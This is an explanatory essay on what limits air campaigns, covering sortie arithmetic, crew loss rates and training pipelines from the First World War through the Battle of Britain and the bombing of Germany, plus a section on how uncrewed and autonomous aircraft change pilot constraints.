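# Pilot losses, autonomous aircraft and the limits on air war

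## What limits an air campaign: aircraft, trained crews and the arithmetic of losses

An air campaign is a series of military flights, over days or years, with a common aim such as destroying an enemy's air force or cutting off an army's supplies. Its basic unit is the sortie, one mission flown by one aircraft. Since the First World War, the size of air campaigns has often depended less on how many aircraft a country could build than on how many trained pilots it could find and keep. Training a recruit for operations takes many months, and an air force can lose pilots in combat much faster than it can train replacements. Uncrewed aircraft, some flown by a person over a data link and some largely by their own software, reduce this dependence on pilots. How much they reduce it, and what limits a campaign afterwards, depends on what was scarce to begin with.

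### What a campaign consumes

A sortie needs a working aircraft, a rested and trained crew, fuel, weapons, mechanics with spare parts, and a base where all of these come together. In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces flew more than 13,000 sorties in 39 days and lost 39 aircraft, according to *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized* (Ellis-Jones, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026) reported that they fired over 11,000 munitions in 16 days of combat, and that the campaign used every type of operational US fighter, bomber and tanker, as well as cargo, reconnaissance, electronic warfare and battle management aircraft. *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimates the cost at around $40 billion. The estimate covers moving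 the forces there and back, munitions, the faster pace of operations, lost equipment, damage to bases, and higher fuel prices.

Time is an input as well. An aircraft that has just landed cannot leave again until ground crews have refuelled, rearmed and repaired it. Sharp (2025), in *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance*, uses a version of a standard formula for this:

sorties per aircraft per day = 24 ÷ (hours in flight + hours of turnaround + hours of maintenance)

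As a hypothetical example, an aircraft that spends four hours in the air, three in turnaround and five in maintenance for each sortie can fly two sorties a day. If moving its base farther back lengthens the flight to eight hours, it can fly only one and a half. Even without any enemy action, a hundred such aircraft would fly fifty fewer sorties a day because of the added distance.

### The binding constraint

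A shortage of any of these inputs can limit a campaign, but usually only one does so at a given moment. That input is the binding constraint, the only one for which an extra unit, with the others unchanged, would allow more effective sorties. If a new aircraft would stand idle because it has no pilot, aircraft are not the binding constraint, however few there are.

Jewell (1998), in *Sortie Generation Capacity of Embarked Airwings*, estimated how many sorties a US Navy carrier with 46 strike fighters could fly in an 18-hour day. Jewell calculated the limit set by each input separately and took the lowest. The aircraft could fly 159 sorties and the deck crews could fuel 213, but the pilots could fly only 70, so the estimate for the carrier was 70.

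Pilots' time limited the carrier's three F/A-18 squadrons to 53 sorties a day, and its F-14 squadron supplied the other 17 of the 70. The F/A-18 squadrons had 51 pilots between them. Two were sick, and duties other than flying took up the equivalent of eight more, which left 41. Each mission needed about six hours of planning and preparation and an hour and a half of debriefing, so a pilot could fly only about 1.3 missions a day. Another pilot would have added about one sortie a day, but another F/A-18 would have added none.

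The limiting resource depends on the task. Laser-guided bombs take longer to load than plain ones, so deck crews using them could arm only 60 aircraft a day, fewer than the pilots could fly. When the F/A-18s stayed aloft through two launch cycles and the ship had only its own tankers, the tankers set the limit. When Jewell freed the pilots from all other duties and held preparation and debriefing to under five hours, the aircraft or the deck crews became the limit instead of the pilots. In some cases pilots and deck crews were both at their limit, and adding more of only one would have achieved nothing.

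Heavy use of an expensive weapon does not necessarily limit the campaign under way. US forces fired 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in Epic Fury, when the Navy expected to receive 110 in the whole fiscal year, so replacing them at that rate would take nearly eight years. Yet Park, in *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired*, judged that the stock, estimated in the low 3,000s, was enough for this war. The risk was that too few would remain for another war, particularly in the western Pacific.

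### Losses per sortie

Jewell's ceilings apply to a single day. Over weeks and months the number of pilots changes, so the first step is to work out how long a crew can expect to last.

Let p be the chance that a crew fails to return from one sortie. The chance of returning is 1 − p, the chance of returning twice is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of completing n sorties is

(1 − p)^n

provided that p stays the same and luck on one sortie has no bearing on the next. At a loss rate of 5% per sortie, about 21% of crews complete 30 sorties. At 1%, about 74% do.

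A tour in RAF Bomber Command, the British heavy bomber force of the Second World War, was 30 missions, after which a crew came off combat flying. According to the Bomber Command Museum Archives, many airmen multiplied 30 by the 3% risk of loss on each raid and concluded that they had a 90% chance of going missing, when the true figure was about 60%. The multiplication overstates an airman's risk because it counts the risk of later raids for men who died on earlier ones. It does give the correct expected loss for a commander who keeps one place in the force filled for 30 raids, replacing each crew that fails to return, which is 0.9 crews.

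| Loss rate per sortie | Crews completing 30 sorties | Crews lost per place over 30 sorties | Crews lost in a month of 10 sorties each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 0.3 | 10% |
| 3% | 40% | 0.9 | 26% |
| 5% | 21% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 10% | 4% | 3.0 | 65% |

The last column shows why it matters whether a loss rate is per sortie or per month. At ten sorties a month, a loss rate of 5% per sortie removes two crews in five within the month.

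The formula is a simplification, but it holds up reasonably well. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked on the statistics of Bomber Command's losses as a young man, recalled in *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) that losses usually ran at about 5% an operation and that about a quarter of crews completed a tour. A steady loss rate of 4.5% would give a quarter. The formula misleads when crews differ in skill. If, to use invented numbers, half of the crews run a 2% risk per sortie and half run 8%, the average is 5%, but about 31% complete 30 sorties instead of 21%, because many of the better crews survive. The survivors' loss rate also falls as the weaker crews are lost, even if no crew improves.

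Commanders tend to stop well before they run out of crews. In the spring of 1944 Bomber Command lost almost 12% of the aircraft it sent on a single raid, and Dyson describes how it then stopped flying so deep into Germany. By comparison, the loss of 39 aircraft in 13,000 sorties over Iran is a rate of 0.3% per sortie. Even that rate overstates the danger to crews. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed 81 aircraft as lost or damaged by October, and at least 45 of them were MQ-9 Reapers, which have no crew on board.

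### Replacing the pilots

Whether a force can bear its losses depends on the training pipeline, meaning the schools, instructors, aircraft, fuel and months that it takes to turn a recruit into a combat-ready pilot. The simplest model has two terms:

next month's pilots = this month's pilots × (1 − monthly loss rate) + graduates

The force stops growing or shrinking when losses equal graduates, which happens when the number of pilots equals graduates ÷ loss rate. With invented numbers, 100 graduates a month sustain 1,000 pilots at a monthly loss rate of 10%, but only 500 at 20%. An air force that begins with 3,000 pilots and one that begins with 300 end up the same size if they train the same number of pilots each month and have the same loss rate, though the larger one has more time to respond to its losses.

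Flying schools lack the time to make up for a sudden rise in losses. A force of 1,000 pilots that loses 10% of them a month can stay the same size by training 100 replacements a month. If its monthly loss rate jumps to 20% and it doubles its intake of recruits the same day, it will have 756 pilots after three months. If the course lasts a year, the force will be down to 534 before the first of the extra recruits graduates.

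Having each pilot fly more often increases total sorties only for a while. A new pilot who faces a 1% risk per sortie flies 100 sorties, on average, before being lost. A hundred graduates a month therefore support about 10,000 sorties a month, whether about 1,000 pilots fly ten each or about 500 fly twenty. A surge adds sorties this month but leaves fewer pilots to fly later. Over the long run, only more graduates or a lower loss rate per sortie can raise the total.

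The model's loss rate has to cover every way a pilot leaves combat flying, including wounds, accidents, exhaustion and the end of a tour. With a thirty-sortie tour and a 1% risk of loss per sortie, the average graduate flies about 26 sorties, compared with 100 without a tour limit, and about three in four leave because their tour ends. Air forces accept this partly to maintain morale and partly because they need experienced pilots to teach the next class.

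### Why aircraft losses and crew losses differ

The same model works for aircraft, with factory output in place of graduates. An air force can lose aircraft and crews at different rates, and the difference can determine which of the two limits the campaign.

In another invented case, factories deliver 150 aircraft a month, schools deliver 100 pilots for single-seat fighters, and the enemy shoots down 20% of the aircraft each month. At that rate the factories can sustain a force of 750 aircraft. If none of the pilots shot down return to duty, the schools can sustain only 500 pilots, and pilots are the binding constraint. If half of them return, the pilots' loss rate falls to 10%, the schools can sustain 1,000, and aircraft become the binding constraint, even though the factories and schools deliver the same numbers as before.

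Whether a shot-down pilot returns to service depends on whether he gets out of the aircraft and where he lands. Dyson said in an interview that about 12% of the men in British bombers that the Germans shot down bailed out successfully, against about 50% in American ones, and he blamed the small British escape hatches. A man who bails out over enemy territory may survive the war, but his air force has usually lost him. Dyson put the share of shot-down British airmen who made their way home at about 1%. A pilot who bails out over home ground can rejoin his squadron. Sabin, in *Why the Allies Won the Air War, 1939-1945*, counts the recovery of pilots and aircraft among the defender's advantages in the Battle of Britain in 1940. German pilots of the First World War, who fought mostly behind their own lines, had a similar advantage.

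The number of aircraft lost is a poor guide to the number of crews lost, in either direction. According to the Congressional Research Service, an Iranian strike in March 2026 damaged five US tankers on the ground at a base in Saudi Arabia, while the crash of one other tanker killed all six people aboard. MiGFlug's *42 Aircraft Lost* reports that friendly fire brought down three two-seat F-15E fighters over Kuwait that month, and that all six crew members ejected and returned. Trying to rescue a crew can also lead to the loss of more aircraft. When another F-15E went down inside Iran, two special operations transports supporting the search were deliberately destroyed. This may be a sensible exchange for an air force that values crews above machines.

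### Novices, veterans and the downward spiral

So far we have treated the loss rate as fixed. In practice it depends partly on who is flying, which gives the model its most dangerous property.

New fighter pilots have died at much higher rates than experienced ones. In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied the records of German fighter pilots in the First World War, counting only fights that ended in a credited victory or in the pilot's death or capture. The pilots lost 24.7% of their first such fights and 7.1% of their fifth. Millikam and Frick's *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning* (1970) reprinted similar calculations by the analyst H. Weiss from both world wars, in which the risk levelled off at about 2% after about ten decisive combats. According to Nellis Air Force Base, a US Air Force study after the Vietnam War found that the first ten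 combat sorties were the most dangerous.

The decline could mean that pilots learn or that the weaker ones die early, and the data fit both explanations. Weiss leaned toward the second because a twentyfold improvement in five fights seemed too large to come from learning. Millikam and Frick suspected that both were at work but found the evidence inconclusive. If pilots learn, more training hours should save lives, since some of that learning can happen before combat. Longer courses would help less, and better selection more, if the decline comes mostly from weaker pilots dying early.

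Weiss built a small model of selection among rescued pilots. In it, one replacement pilot in ten is a "Hawk" who beats any ordinary pilot, and the air force sends rescued pilots back to combat only if they have already scored a victory. If 80% of pilots survive being shot down and all the survivors are rescued, the force becomes three times as effective. Rescuing pilots without this selection saves training costs but adds little fighting power.

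On either explanation, replacing a veteran with a novice raises the average loss rate. A force that loses pilots quickly therefore fills up with novices and loses pilots faster still. Shortening training to replace them sooner can make matters worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an air force shortens its course and raises output from 100 graduates a month to 150, but the monthly loss rate rises from 10% to 20% because the graduates are less able. The force it can sustain falls from 1,000 pilots to 750. A shorter course would enlarge the force only if output grew by a larger proportion than the loss rate, and the extra pilots would still be less able. Sabin describes a "vicious circle" of this kind in Germany in 1944, when shorter training led to heavier combat losses and more accidents, and fuel shortages also cut into training.

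The spiral occurs only if skill affects survival, which it apparently did not for British night bombers. Dyson compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operations and found no difference in their losses. German night fighters fired upward from beneath the bombers, where crews could not see them, so experienced crews had no more chance to react than beginners. Bomber Command continued to tell its crews that experience would protect them.

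### Taking the crew out of the aircraft

Every term above applies to crewed aircraft. A remotely piloted aircraft has nobody on board, and its operator flies it over a data link. If it is shot down, the owner loses the aircraft, but the operator can fly another. In the model, the only remaining losses of operators come from illness, resignation and attacks on the places they work from. If those losses come to 2% a month, an invented figure, 100 graduates a month sustain 5,000 operators, compared with 1,000 pilots at a 10% loss rate. Operators also accumulate experience, because they survive the fights they lose and can learn from them. But each aircraft in the air still needs an operator, and long flights need several in shifts.

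Software flies an autonomous aircraft and carries out some or all of its mission without continuous human control. The degree of autonomy depends on which tasks the software takes over. At the lowest level, it holds a course and follows a programmed route. At the next level, terminal guidance, it steers a drone over the last stretch to its target after the operator has chosen the target or the link has failed. More autonomous software can fly a whole mission while a human supervises and decides when to use weapons. At the highest level, it also selects and attacks targets without human approval. An aircraft's autonomy can vary by task, so it might fly itself home but need a person's approval to fire.

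In the model, autonomy changes the operator ratio, the number of uncrewed vehicles that one operator can run at once. A hundred operators on duty can keep 100 aircraft in the air at a ratio of one, and 500 at a ratio of five. If software replaces the pilot's skill entirely, the training term changes too. Vernon, in a 2025 essay on drone air forces, argues that software pilots take more effort to train at first but that an air force can then copy them as needed. Every copy would start with the full skill of the original, so replacing losses would not bring in novices and lead to further losses. The copies would also share the original's weaknesses, so an enemy who found a way to beat one could raise the loss rate of the whole fleet at once.

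Software pilots can be copied, but their aircraft still have to be built. Vernon himself thinks the winner in air-to-air combat might be a software pilot in a $200 million fighter, and a fleet of those would depend on factories as much as a crewed fleet does. The survival formula also applies to uncrewed aircraft. In an illustration by Sharp, a fleet of 500 uncrewed jets losing 8% per sortie is gone in 23 days.

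Removing the pilots does not always add sorties. If Jewell's carrier no longer needed pilots, its limit with light bombs would rise from 70 sorties a day to at most 133, because the crews who load the bombs could not ready more aircraft than that. With laser-guided bombs, those crews could ready only 60 aircraft a day, so the carrier would gain nothing.

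## 1914 to 1940: air forces find that pilots are harder to replace than aircraft

### April 1917

When the British army attacked at Arras in April 1917, its air service, the Royal Flying Corps (RFC), outnumbered the Germans opposite but had one of its worst months of the war. *Bloody April Revisited* (Bechthold, 2018) gives British strength along the whole front as 754 aircraft, against 264 German. During the month the RFC lost 275 aircraft to enemy action and suffered 421 casualties, nearly half of them fatal. Magdalen College, Oxford's *The Western Front January–June 1917* gives lower figures of about 151 aircraft and 316 aircrew, probably because it defines a loss more narrowly.

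Although the Germans had better fighters, the British commander, Hugh Trenchard, sent patrols up to 25 miles behind the German lines to keep enemy fighters away from the slow aircraft that directed British artillery. Damaged aircraft had to fly home against the prevailing west wind, and the Royal Flying Corps lost any men who came down short of the British lines, even if they landed unhurt.

The replacements had little experience. An accident had kept Arthur Gould Lee in England long enough to build up 85 hours of flying before he reached his squadron in May. He wrote that others were arriving with 15 to 20 hours, perhaps five of them on the type they would fight in. According to Bechthold, the average flying time before a man became a casualty fell from 295 hours in August 1916 to 92 in April 1917. Continuous patrols over the battle area would have taken 300 to 400 sorties a day, but the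 RFC passed 300 on only two days that month because it lacked aircraft and good weather as well as pilots.

Popular accounts give the airmen much shorter lives. The historian Denis Winter put the average at 17½ flying hours, and Orion Books' *The story of the decimation of the Royal Flying Corps over Arras* puts a new junior officer's life expectancy at eleven days. Eleven days cannot have been the average for the whole force. Had the RFC lost just one man per aircraft every eleven days, it would have lost about 2,000 in April, but it had 421 casualties. Its 754 aircraft had at least 1,100 seats, so the monthly loss rate was at most 38%. That implies an average stay of at least eleven weeks. This rough estimate is close to the official assumption for 1918. *Logistics and the Battle of Britain*, by Dye, notes that British planners setting that year's training targets assumed a single-seat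 fighter pilot would last ten weeks. Newcomers probably did die sooner than average.

### Deaths in training and the reform of instruction

Many books repeat an unreliable claim that more than half of the British pilots who died in the First World War died while learning to fly. *RFC/RNAS/RAF training deaths 100 years on* (MikeMeech, 2016), a forum discussion, traces the claim to Winter, who wrote that 8,000 of 14,166 dead pilots had died in training in Britain. That total is impossible, since fewer than 10,000 members of the British air services died, counting all ranks and all causes.

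In *Recruiting and Training the Royal Flying Corps*, Spruce (2023) used the surviving accident cards to attribute 1,362 deaths to training in Britain, or 15% of the 8,820 dead he counted. Adding the schools in Canada, Egypt and the United States brings the share to about 20%. That is far lower than legend has it, and slightly below the 23% he calculates for the Second World War, but it was still a heavy loss. Where the cards allowed a judgement, Spruce attributed four in five accidents to the pilot. A common cause of death was turning back towards the airfield after an engine failure, which instructors repeatedly told pupils never to do.

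The best-known reformer of this system was Robert Smith-Barry, who took over a training squadron at Gosport, on England's south coast, at the end of 1916. Instructors could already fly with pupils in aircraft with two sets of controls, but Smith-Barry wanted at least half of this dual instruction to come after the pupil's first solo flight, so that the instructor could correct bad habits. Pupils also learned to get out of dangerous situations by entering them on purpose, first with an instructor and then alone. In the autumn of 1917 the RFC sent 500 copies of his notes to its training squadrons and ordered all new instructors to learn the method.

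The RAF Museum's *First World War flying training* credits the Gosport system with helping to produce capable pilots quickly while reducing accidents. Spruce (2024), in *The Man and the Myth*, accepts that Smith-Barry's ideas had an effect but thinks admirers exaggerated it. Smith-Barry had tried his methods on only about sixty pupils when he began training instructors, and his biographer relied on pamphlets that Smith-Barry had printed in 1939 to help himself get a job. Total deaths do not show an obvious improvement. Spruce counts 481 deaths in flying accidents in 1917 and 1,282 in 1918 in the countries where the RFC trained, an increase by a factor of about 2.7. Monthly output of pilots grew by about the same factor, from 388 in March 1917 to 1,082 in March 1918. Deaths per graduate therefore seem to have changed little, although the risk per hour of flying probably fell because courses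 had become longer.

The larger change was the growth of the training system. By November 1918 a pilot trained for ten or eleven months and rarely left for France with fewer than 50 to 60 flying hours. The schools turned out 1,220 pilots in the last month of the war, when the squadrons in France needed an estimated 1,021. Britain had lengthened its courses and raised its output at the same time, but to do so the training depots in Britain used nearly 70 airfields and almost 3,800 aircraft, which were therefore not available at the front.

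### Fighters and pilots in the Battle of Britain

Between the wars, British planners expected to have to replace fighters much faster than pilots. Dye describes an Air Staff memorandum of 1933 that assumed monthly losses of 100% for home-defence fighters and 30% for their pilots. At those rates, fifty squadrons would lose about 1,000 aircraft and 300 pilots a month. The Air Ministry then secured the factories and, rather late, the repair shops that such losses would require.

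Pilot training got less attention. Moore (2021), in *Going downhill*, reports that in 1938 only 200 of the RAF's 2,500 reserve pilots were fit to join a squadron at once. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, resisted creating special units to prepare pilots for operations because they would take modern fighters from his squadrons. When war came, the two units he had accepted could produce only half of the planned 1,100 pilots a year. The RAF then lost nearly 280 fighter pilots killed, missing or captured in the campaign in France.

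The Luftwaffe began its main effort against Britain in the summer of 1940. By Sabin's figures, about 1,000 British Hurricanes and Spitfires were destroyed or seriously damaged from July to September, while 1,250 were built. Repair shops returned many more. In August, the worst month, Dye counts 594 aircraft lost or damaged and 527 new and repaired aircraft to replace them. The RAF made up the difference from reserves. By September, replacements again exceeded losses and damage. On 11 August the squadrons had 1,095 Hurricanes and Spitfires, six more than their authorised number, and 990 were ready to fly.

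They had fewer combat-ready pilots than that, as the figures Moore gives for the same squadrons show:

| Hurricane and Spitfire squadrons, 1940 | 1 August | 15 August | 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat-ready pilots | 893 | 846 | 828 |
| Pilots not yet combat-ready | 164 | 104 | 107 |
| Shortfall of all pilots against 26 per squadron | 230 | 337 | 352 |

More fighters would have done little to help a force this short of pilots. At the end of August the average squadron had about 17 combat-ready pilots instead of the intended 26. It could still put up a formation, but it had few spare pilots to cover for rest, leave or sickness, so the first effect of the shortage was exhaustion.

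The number of graduates was not obviously too low. Dye puts pilot casualties at a little over 20% a month in August and September 1940, and the output of the operational training units, the last stage before a squadron, at about 260 a month. In the simple replacement model, that output would sustain 1,300 pilots. But the model assumes that a graduate can do the job of the man he replaces, and in August he usually could not. Moore cites a contemporary calculation that 62 squadrons fighting at this intensity needed 108 fully trained pilots a week, nearly twice the units' total output, which included pilots who were not fully trained.

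### How Fighter Command filled the gap

The RAF's first remedy was to shorten its courses. Until May 1940 fighter pilots trained for 28 weeks before joining a squadron, and from June they trained for 21. The RAF halved the operational course from four weeks to two, which left time for little more than learning to handle a Hurricane or Spitfire. Squadrons had to teach the rest, which they could do in July but not once the Germans began attacking airfields in late August. That month the RAF also cut the two flying school courses that preceded the operational course to a combined 15 weeks. The head of Flying Training Command, Lawrence Pattinson, warned that the pupils would not be fit to fly operational aircraft and would have more accidents. Those pupils graduated too late for the Battle of Britain, and squadrons were still filling gaps in their training in 1941.

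Pilots who were already trained were more valuable than new recruits. The RAF took about fifty volunteers for its fighter squadrons from light bomber and army co-operation squadrons, and the navy lent several dozen pilots. According to the New Zealand official history (NZETC online collection), 60 New Zealanders were in the fighter squadrons at the start of July, and 95 had served by the end of October. The battle also involved 145 Poles and 88 Czechoslovaks, many of whom had fought the Germans over their own countries or France. They brought years of training that Britain had not paid for, but they needed time to learn British aircraft and radio procedure.

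In early September Dowding told a meeting at his headquarters that the command must prepare to "go downhill", and he divided his squadrons into three grades. The 29 A squadrons, most of them in the south-east, were always to have at least 16 combat-ready pilots each. Five and a half B squadrons stood in reserve at the same strength, with a few trainees. The 19 C squadrons, in quieter areas, kept as few as three combat-ready pilots each to train newcomers and sent the rest to the A squadrons. The plan turned a third of the force into training units during the battle. It concentrated skilled pilots where the fighting was, and nearly half of the pilots who then joined the south-eastern squadrons had served there before.

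Across all its aircraft types, Fighter Command had 1,046 combat-ready pilots at the end of July and 1,042 at the end of October, when it also had 464 who were not combat-ready. Moore points out that the historian Stephen Bungay counted both groups when he said the command was 40% stronger by November.

### The German side and the advantage of home ground

The Luftwaffe was losing aircraft and crews at a rate it could not sustain. According to Sabin, about 1,000 German fighters and nearly 1,200 bombers were destroyed or severely damaged from July to September, against production of 920 fighters and 1,130 bombers. Repairs helped less than in Britain. Dye reports that the Luftwaffe got back only 400 repaired Bf 109s, its single-engined fighter, in all of 1940.

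German bombers could not survive by day without Bf 109 escorts, and each bomber needed two, sometimes three. The Luftwaffe had 600 to 700 Bf 109s available on a given day, so it could send at most 250 to 300 of its 1,800 bombers on a daylight attack.

The Luftwaffe was running short of fighter pilots too. By the historian Williamson Murray's count, the Bf 109 units lost 11% of their pilots in July, 15% in August and 23% in September. Dye blames a long neglect of training for the Luftwaffe's failure to keep up. Even on a low estimate of British strength, Fighter Command had about 250 more single-seat pilots than the Luftwaffe in September.

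Geography widened the difference because only the British could recover pilots who bailed out over England. Britain could therefore lose more fighters than Germany and still lose fewer trained men. From July to October, Britain lost over 900 Hurricanes and Spitfires on operations, while Germany lost 600 Bf 109s. In July, when much of the fighting took place over the Channel, the two sides' losses were fairly even. Sabin reports that after the Germans turned to London in September, at the limit of the Bf 109's range, they had two aircraft shot down for every British one.

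### Did the RAF nearly run out of pilots?

Several historians think that the pilot shortage did not bring Fighter Command close to defeat in the Battle of Britain. Dye argues that with 260 new pilots a month the shortage was unlikely to become desperate, and that Fighter Command's lead in pilots grew as the battle went on. Sabin agrees that the RAF ran shorter of skilled pilots than of aircraft, but finds it hard to see how the result could have been very different. He traces the idea of a narrow escape to British overestimates of German strength and German underestimates of British strength. Moore takes the crisis more seriously, because Dowding's headquarters was counting combat-ready pilots and their number was not recovering.

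Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. The Hurricane and Spitfire squadrons lost a net 65 combat-ready pilots in August, about 7%. At that rate, they would still have had about 700 at the end of October, when the weather would have ruled out an invasion. The decline could have sped up, because tired or inexperienced pilots are more likely to be killed, but the force was some way from collapse. The evidence supports the more modest claim that Britain in 1940 could replace a fighter aircraft more easily than a combat-ready pilot.

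### Moving the schools overseas

The pilot shortage continued after the battle. In the first three months of 1941, the fighter training units produced 471 pilots, about a third of the number Fighter Command had calculated it would need in heavy fighting. Moore describes waterlogged grass airfields, a lack of spare parts that grounded a fifth of one type of advanced trainer, and disputes over how many of the country's new aircraft should go to schools. Fighter Command also had to give up more than 200 pilots to serve as instructors in new units.

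In the winter of 1917–18, the weather at Britain's training depots allowed flying in only about 55% of daylight hours, by Spruce's calculation. The Royal Flying Corps had opened schools in Canada in 1917 and moved part of their work to Texas for the winter.

The British Commonwealth Air Training Plan repeated this on a far larger scale. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand signed the agreement in December 1939, so its planners drew on the First World War and pre-war estimates, not on the Battle of Britain. Canada offered room for airfields, safety from German attack and a nearby source of American aircraft and engines. The plan did not help Dowding in 1940, because its first pilots graduated only that autumn and many of them stayed in Canada to teach.

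The plan had trained 131,553 aircrew in Canada by the time it ended in March 1945. Of these, 49,808 were pilots, and most of the rest were navigators, bomb aimers, radio operators and gunners. The plan's members had begun to close schools in 1944 because they had more trained airmen than their squadrons could use.

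## The air war over Germany, 1942 to 1945: one side replaced its crews and the other could not

Many of the men who trained in Canada went on to Bomber Command, which was attacking German cities by night. In January 1943 the US Eighth Air Force, flying from England, began attacking Germany by day. In their worst months, both bomber forces and the German fighter force opposing them each lost at least a fifth of their strength. The bomber forces recovered because they could replace their losses. In *Strategy for Defeat*, Murray (1983) calculated the Luftwaffe's monthly losses of pilots and aircraft from its own records.

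### Bomber Command over Berlin

Bomber Command began 1943 with 764 aircraft in its front-line squadrons and wrote off 2,751 during the year, according to *Attrition over the Reich*, the chapter of Murray's book on the following winter. Yet in January 1944 it had 1,224, so it must have received about 3,200 new aircraft in twelve months. A write-off did not always mean the loss of a crew, because some men walked away from crashes in England, but most of the aircraft that failed to return were lost with their crews.

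In November 1943 Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, told Winston Churchill that the British and Americans together could wreck Berlin with the loss of 400 to 500 aircraft, and that Germany would then lose the war. The Americans did not bomb Berlin until March 1944, when Bomber Command had already been attacking it for months. From November to March, Bomber Command lost 1,128 aircraft on night operations against all targets.

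The distance to Berlin gave German night fighters time to find the bombers on the way in and again on the way out. The city lay beyond the range of the best British navigation aids, and winter cloud usually hid it. The British had already raided Berlin three times at the end of the summer, losing 123 aircraft. Photographs from those raids showed only 27 of 1,179 bombers within three miles of the aiming point, so most of the bombers that got through the defences still achieved little.

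On the Berlin raids, losses per sortie rose from 4% in November to 4.8% in December and 6.1% in January. November's figure was low partly because the weather kept some German fighters on the ground. By the survival formula, 29% of crews would complete a tour of 30 missions at November's rate, but only about half as many, 15%, would at January's.

Murray judges that no air force could have sustained January's losses for long. In February Harris sent most of his raids to less dangerous targets in southern and western Germany. He attacked Berlin again on 24 March and lost 73 bombers, 9.1% of those sent. Six days later he lost 108 in the raid on Nuremberg, including aircraft that crashed on the way home. It was the last deep raid for some time, partly because the bombers were needed for the coming invasion of France.

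### What a tour was for

Tours supplied the schools with instructors. They also helped morale, but only while crews believed they might finish one, and few did that winter. More crews turned back early, and some dropped their largest bomb in the North Sea to lighten the aircraft and climb out of danger. *Attrition over the Reich* attributes the fall in morale partly to poor results. Although 813 bombers were lost in the earlier attacks on Hamburg and 923 in those on the Ruhr, the crews had been able to see what they had destroyed.

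The historian Martin Middlebrook worked out what became of the men who served in Bomber Command long enough to have had a chance of completing a tour. Murray reproduces the figures in his *Conclusion*:

| Outcome | Share of aircrew |
|---|---|
| Died on operations | 51% |
| Died in crashes over England | 9% |
| Badly hurt in a crash | 3% |
| Taken prisoner | 12% |
| Shot down but evaded capture | 1% |
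| Survived unharmed | 24% |

The last figure agrees with Dyson's recollection that about a quarter of crews finished. Three men in five died, counting deaths in England as well as those on operations.

German fighter pilots had no fixed tours of duty. A pilot who survived his first fights flew until he was dead, disabled or too tired to avoid a fatal mistake, and Murray thinks well over 90% of those who served during the war eventually became casualties. The Luftwaffe got more sorties from its experienced pilots as a result, but it sent fewer of them back to teach.

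### The Eighth Air Force runs short of crews

American air commanders entered the war believing that heavy bombers in close formation could defend themselves without fighter escort. On 17 August 1943 they lost 59 bombers in attacks on ball-bearing production at Schweinfurt and fighter production at Regensburg, according to *Big Air Battle*, a newspaper report from January 1944. On 6 September, 45 of the 338 bombers sent to Stuttgart failed to return.

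In the second week of October the Eighth Air Force lost 88 bombers in three days, and with them 18% of its available crews. After three days' rest it went back to Schweinfurt and lost 60 more, or 20.7% of the force. At that rate, a crew would have had about a 10% chance of surviving ten raids. In all, the Eighth lost 148 bombers that week, and with them almost a third of the crews available that month.

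The average loss rate for 1943 was much lower. Dominion's *Crippling German Fighter Arm* (1944) reported a US War Department figure of 1,037 American bombers lost that year, "under 4 per cent", presumably of sorties. Most missions had flown to nearer targets with fighter escort, and the losses fell heavily on the few that flew deep into Germany without it.

After Schweinfurt the bombers stopped flying beyond the range of their escorts. On 26 November they attacked Bremen and lost 25 of 491 aircraft, or 5.1%, a rate that Murray thinks the Eighth Air Force could accept. Both bomber commands kept flying at losses of about 5% per sortie and changed their targets when losses stayed well above that, which suggests a similar limit. This limit varied with the supply of new crews and their willingness to fly.

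New crews were arriving in large numbers. By 3 November, less than three weeks after Schweinfurt, the Eighth Air Force could send 539 bombers to Wilhelmshaven. Its heavy bomber strength over the following months shows which input was scarcer:

| Month | Crews assigned | Crews available | Fully operational bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1943 | 661 | 409 | 461 |
| October 1943 | 820 | 479 | 535 |
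| December 1943 | 1,556 | 949 | 752 |
| February 1944 | 1,683 | 1,155 | 1,046 |
| April 1944 | 1,776 | 1,148 | 1,323 |
| June 1944 | 2,863 | 2,034 | 2,123 |

In the autumn of 1943 the Eighth Air Force had more bombers than crews to fly them. From December to February it had more crews than bombers, but from March to June 1944 it was short of crews again, even though it was winning. The number of available crews limited the size of its raids, but that number kept rising.

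### Planning for trainers

The United States had begun preparing this supply in 1940, before it entered the war. When the War Department asked for 800 more combat aircraft, planners calculated that training crews for them would take 1,792 more training aircraft, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. Reserves and other types of aircraft brought the total request to more than 3,000.

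The plan the army adopted in June 1940 called for 12,835 aircraft by April 1942. Of these, 6,831 were to be trainers and only 3,873 were for combat units. The priority given to trainers was one reason the Army Air Corps had few modern combat aircraft in 1941. At the end of March that year, its main striking force had 543 combat aircraft, only 38 of them fit for a modern war.

By contrast, trainers made up 9% of the aircraft Germany built in 1941 and 7% in 1942, according to production figures in *The Luftwaffe and Its War of Attrition* (Priest, 1995), a US Air War College paper. A year's production is not quite comparable with a plan for a whole fleet, but that difference can't explain a gap this wide. Germany entered the war with a working air force and needed fewer trainers to begin with. It also expected to win before a larger training system could justify the investment.

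### The German fighter force in 1943

In 1943 the German fighter force had an average of 2,105 pilots and lost 2,967 killed, wounded or missing. Losses could reach 141% of average strength because replacements became casualties too. The average loss was 11.7% a month. If every pilot ran the same risk, about 22% of those present at the start of the year would still have been flying at the end.

The Luftwaffe's schools almost doubled their output of new fighter pilots, from 1,662 in 1942 to 3,276 in 1943. By Murray's count, that was about 300 more than the Luftwaffe lost in 1943. Priest puts the year's losses at 3,413, which is 137 more than the schools produced. By either count, the Luftwaffe could not build a reserve of pilots for 1944.

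Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, did not see the danger. In October 1943 his generals told him that the night fighters had lost 12 crews in June, 38 in July, 57 in August and 53 in September. Göring averaged the four months and took comfort from the result, one and one-third crews a night. The average hid how sharply losses had risen since June, and the force was so small that August's losses alone were 9.8% of its crews.

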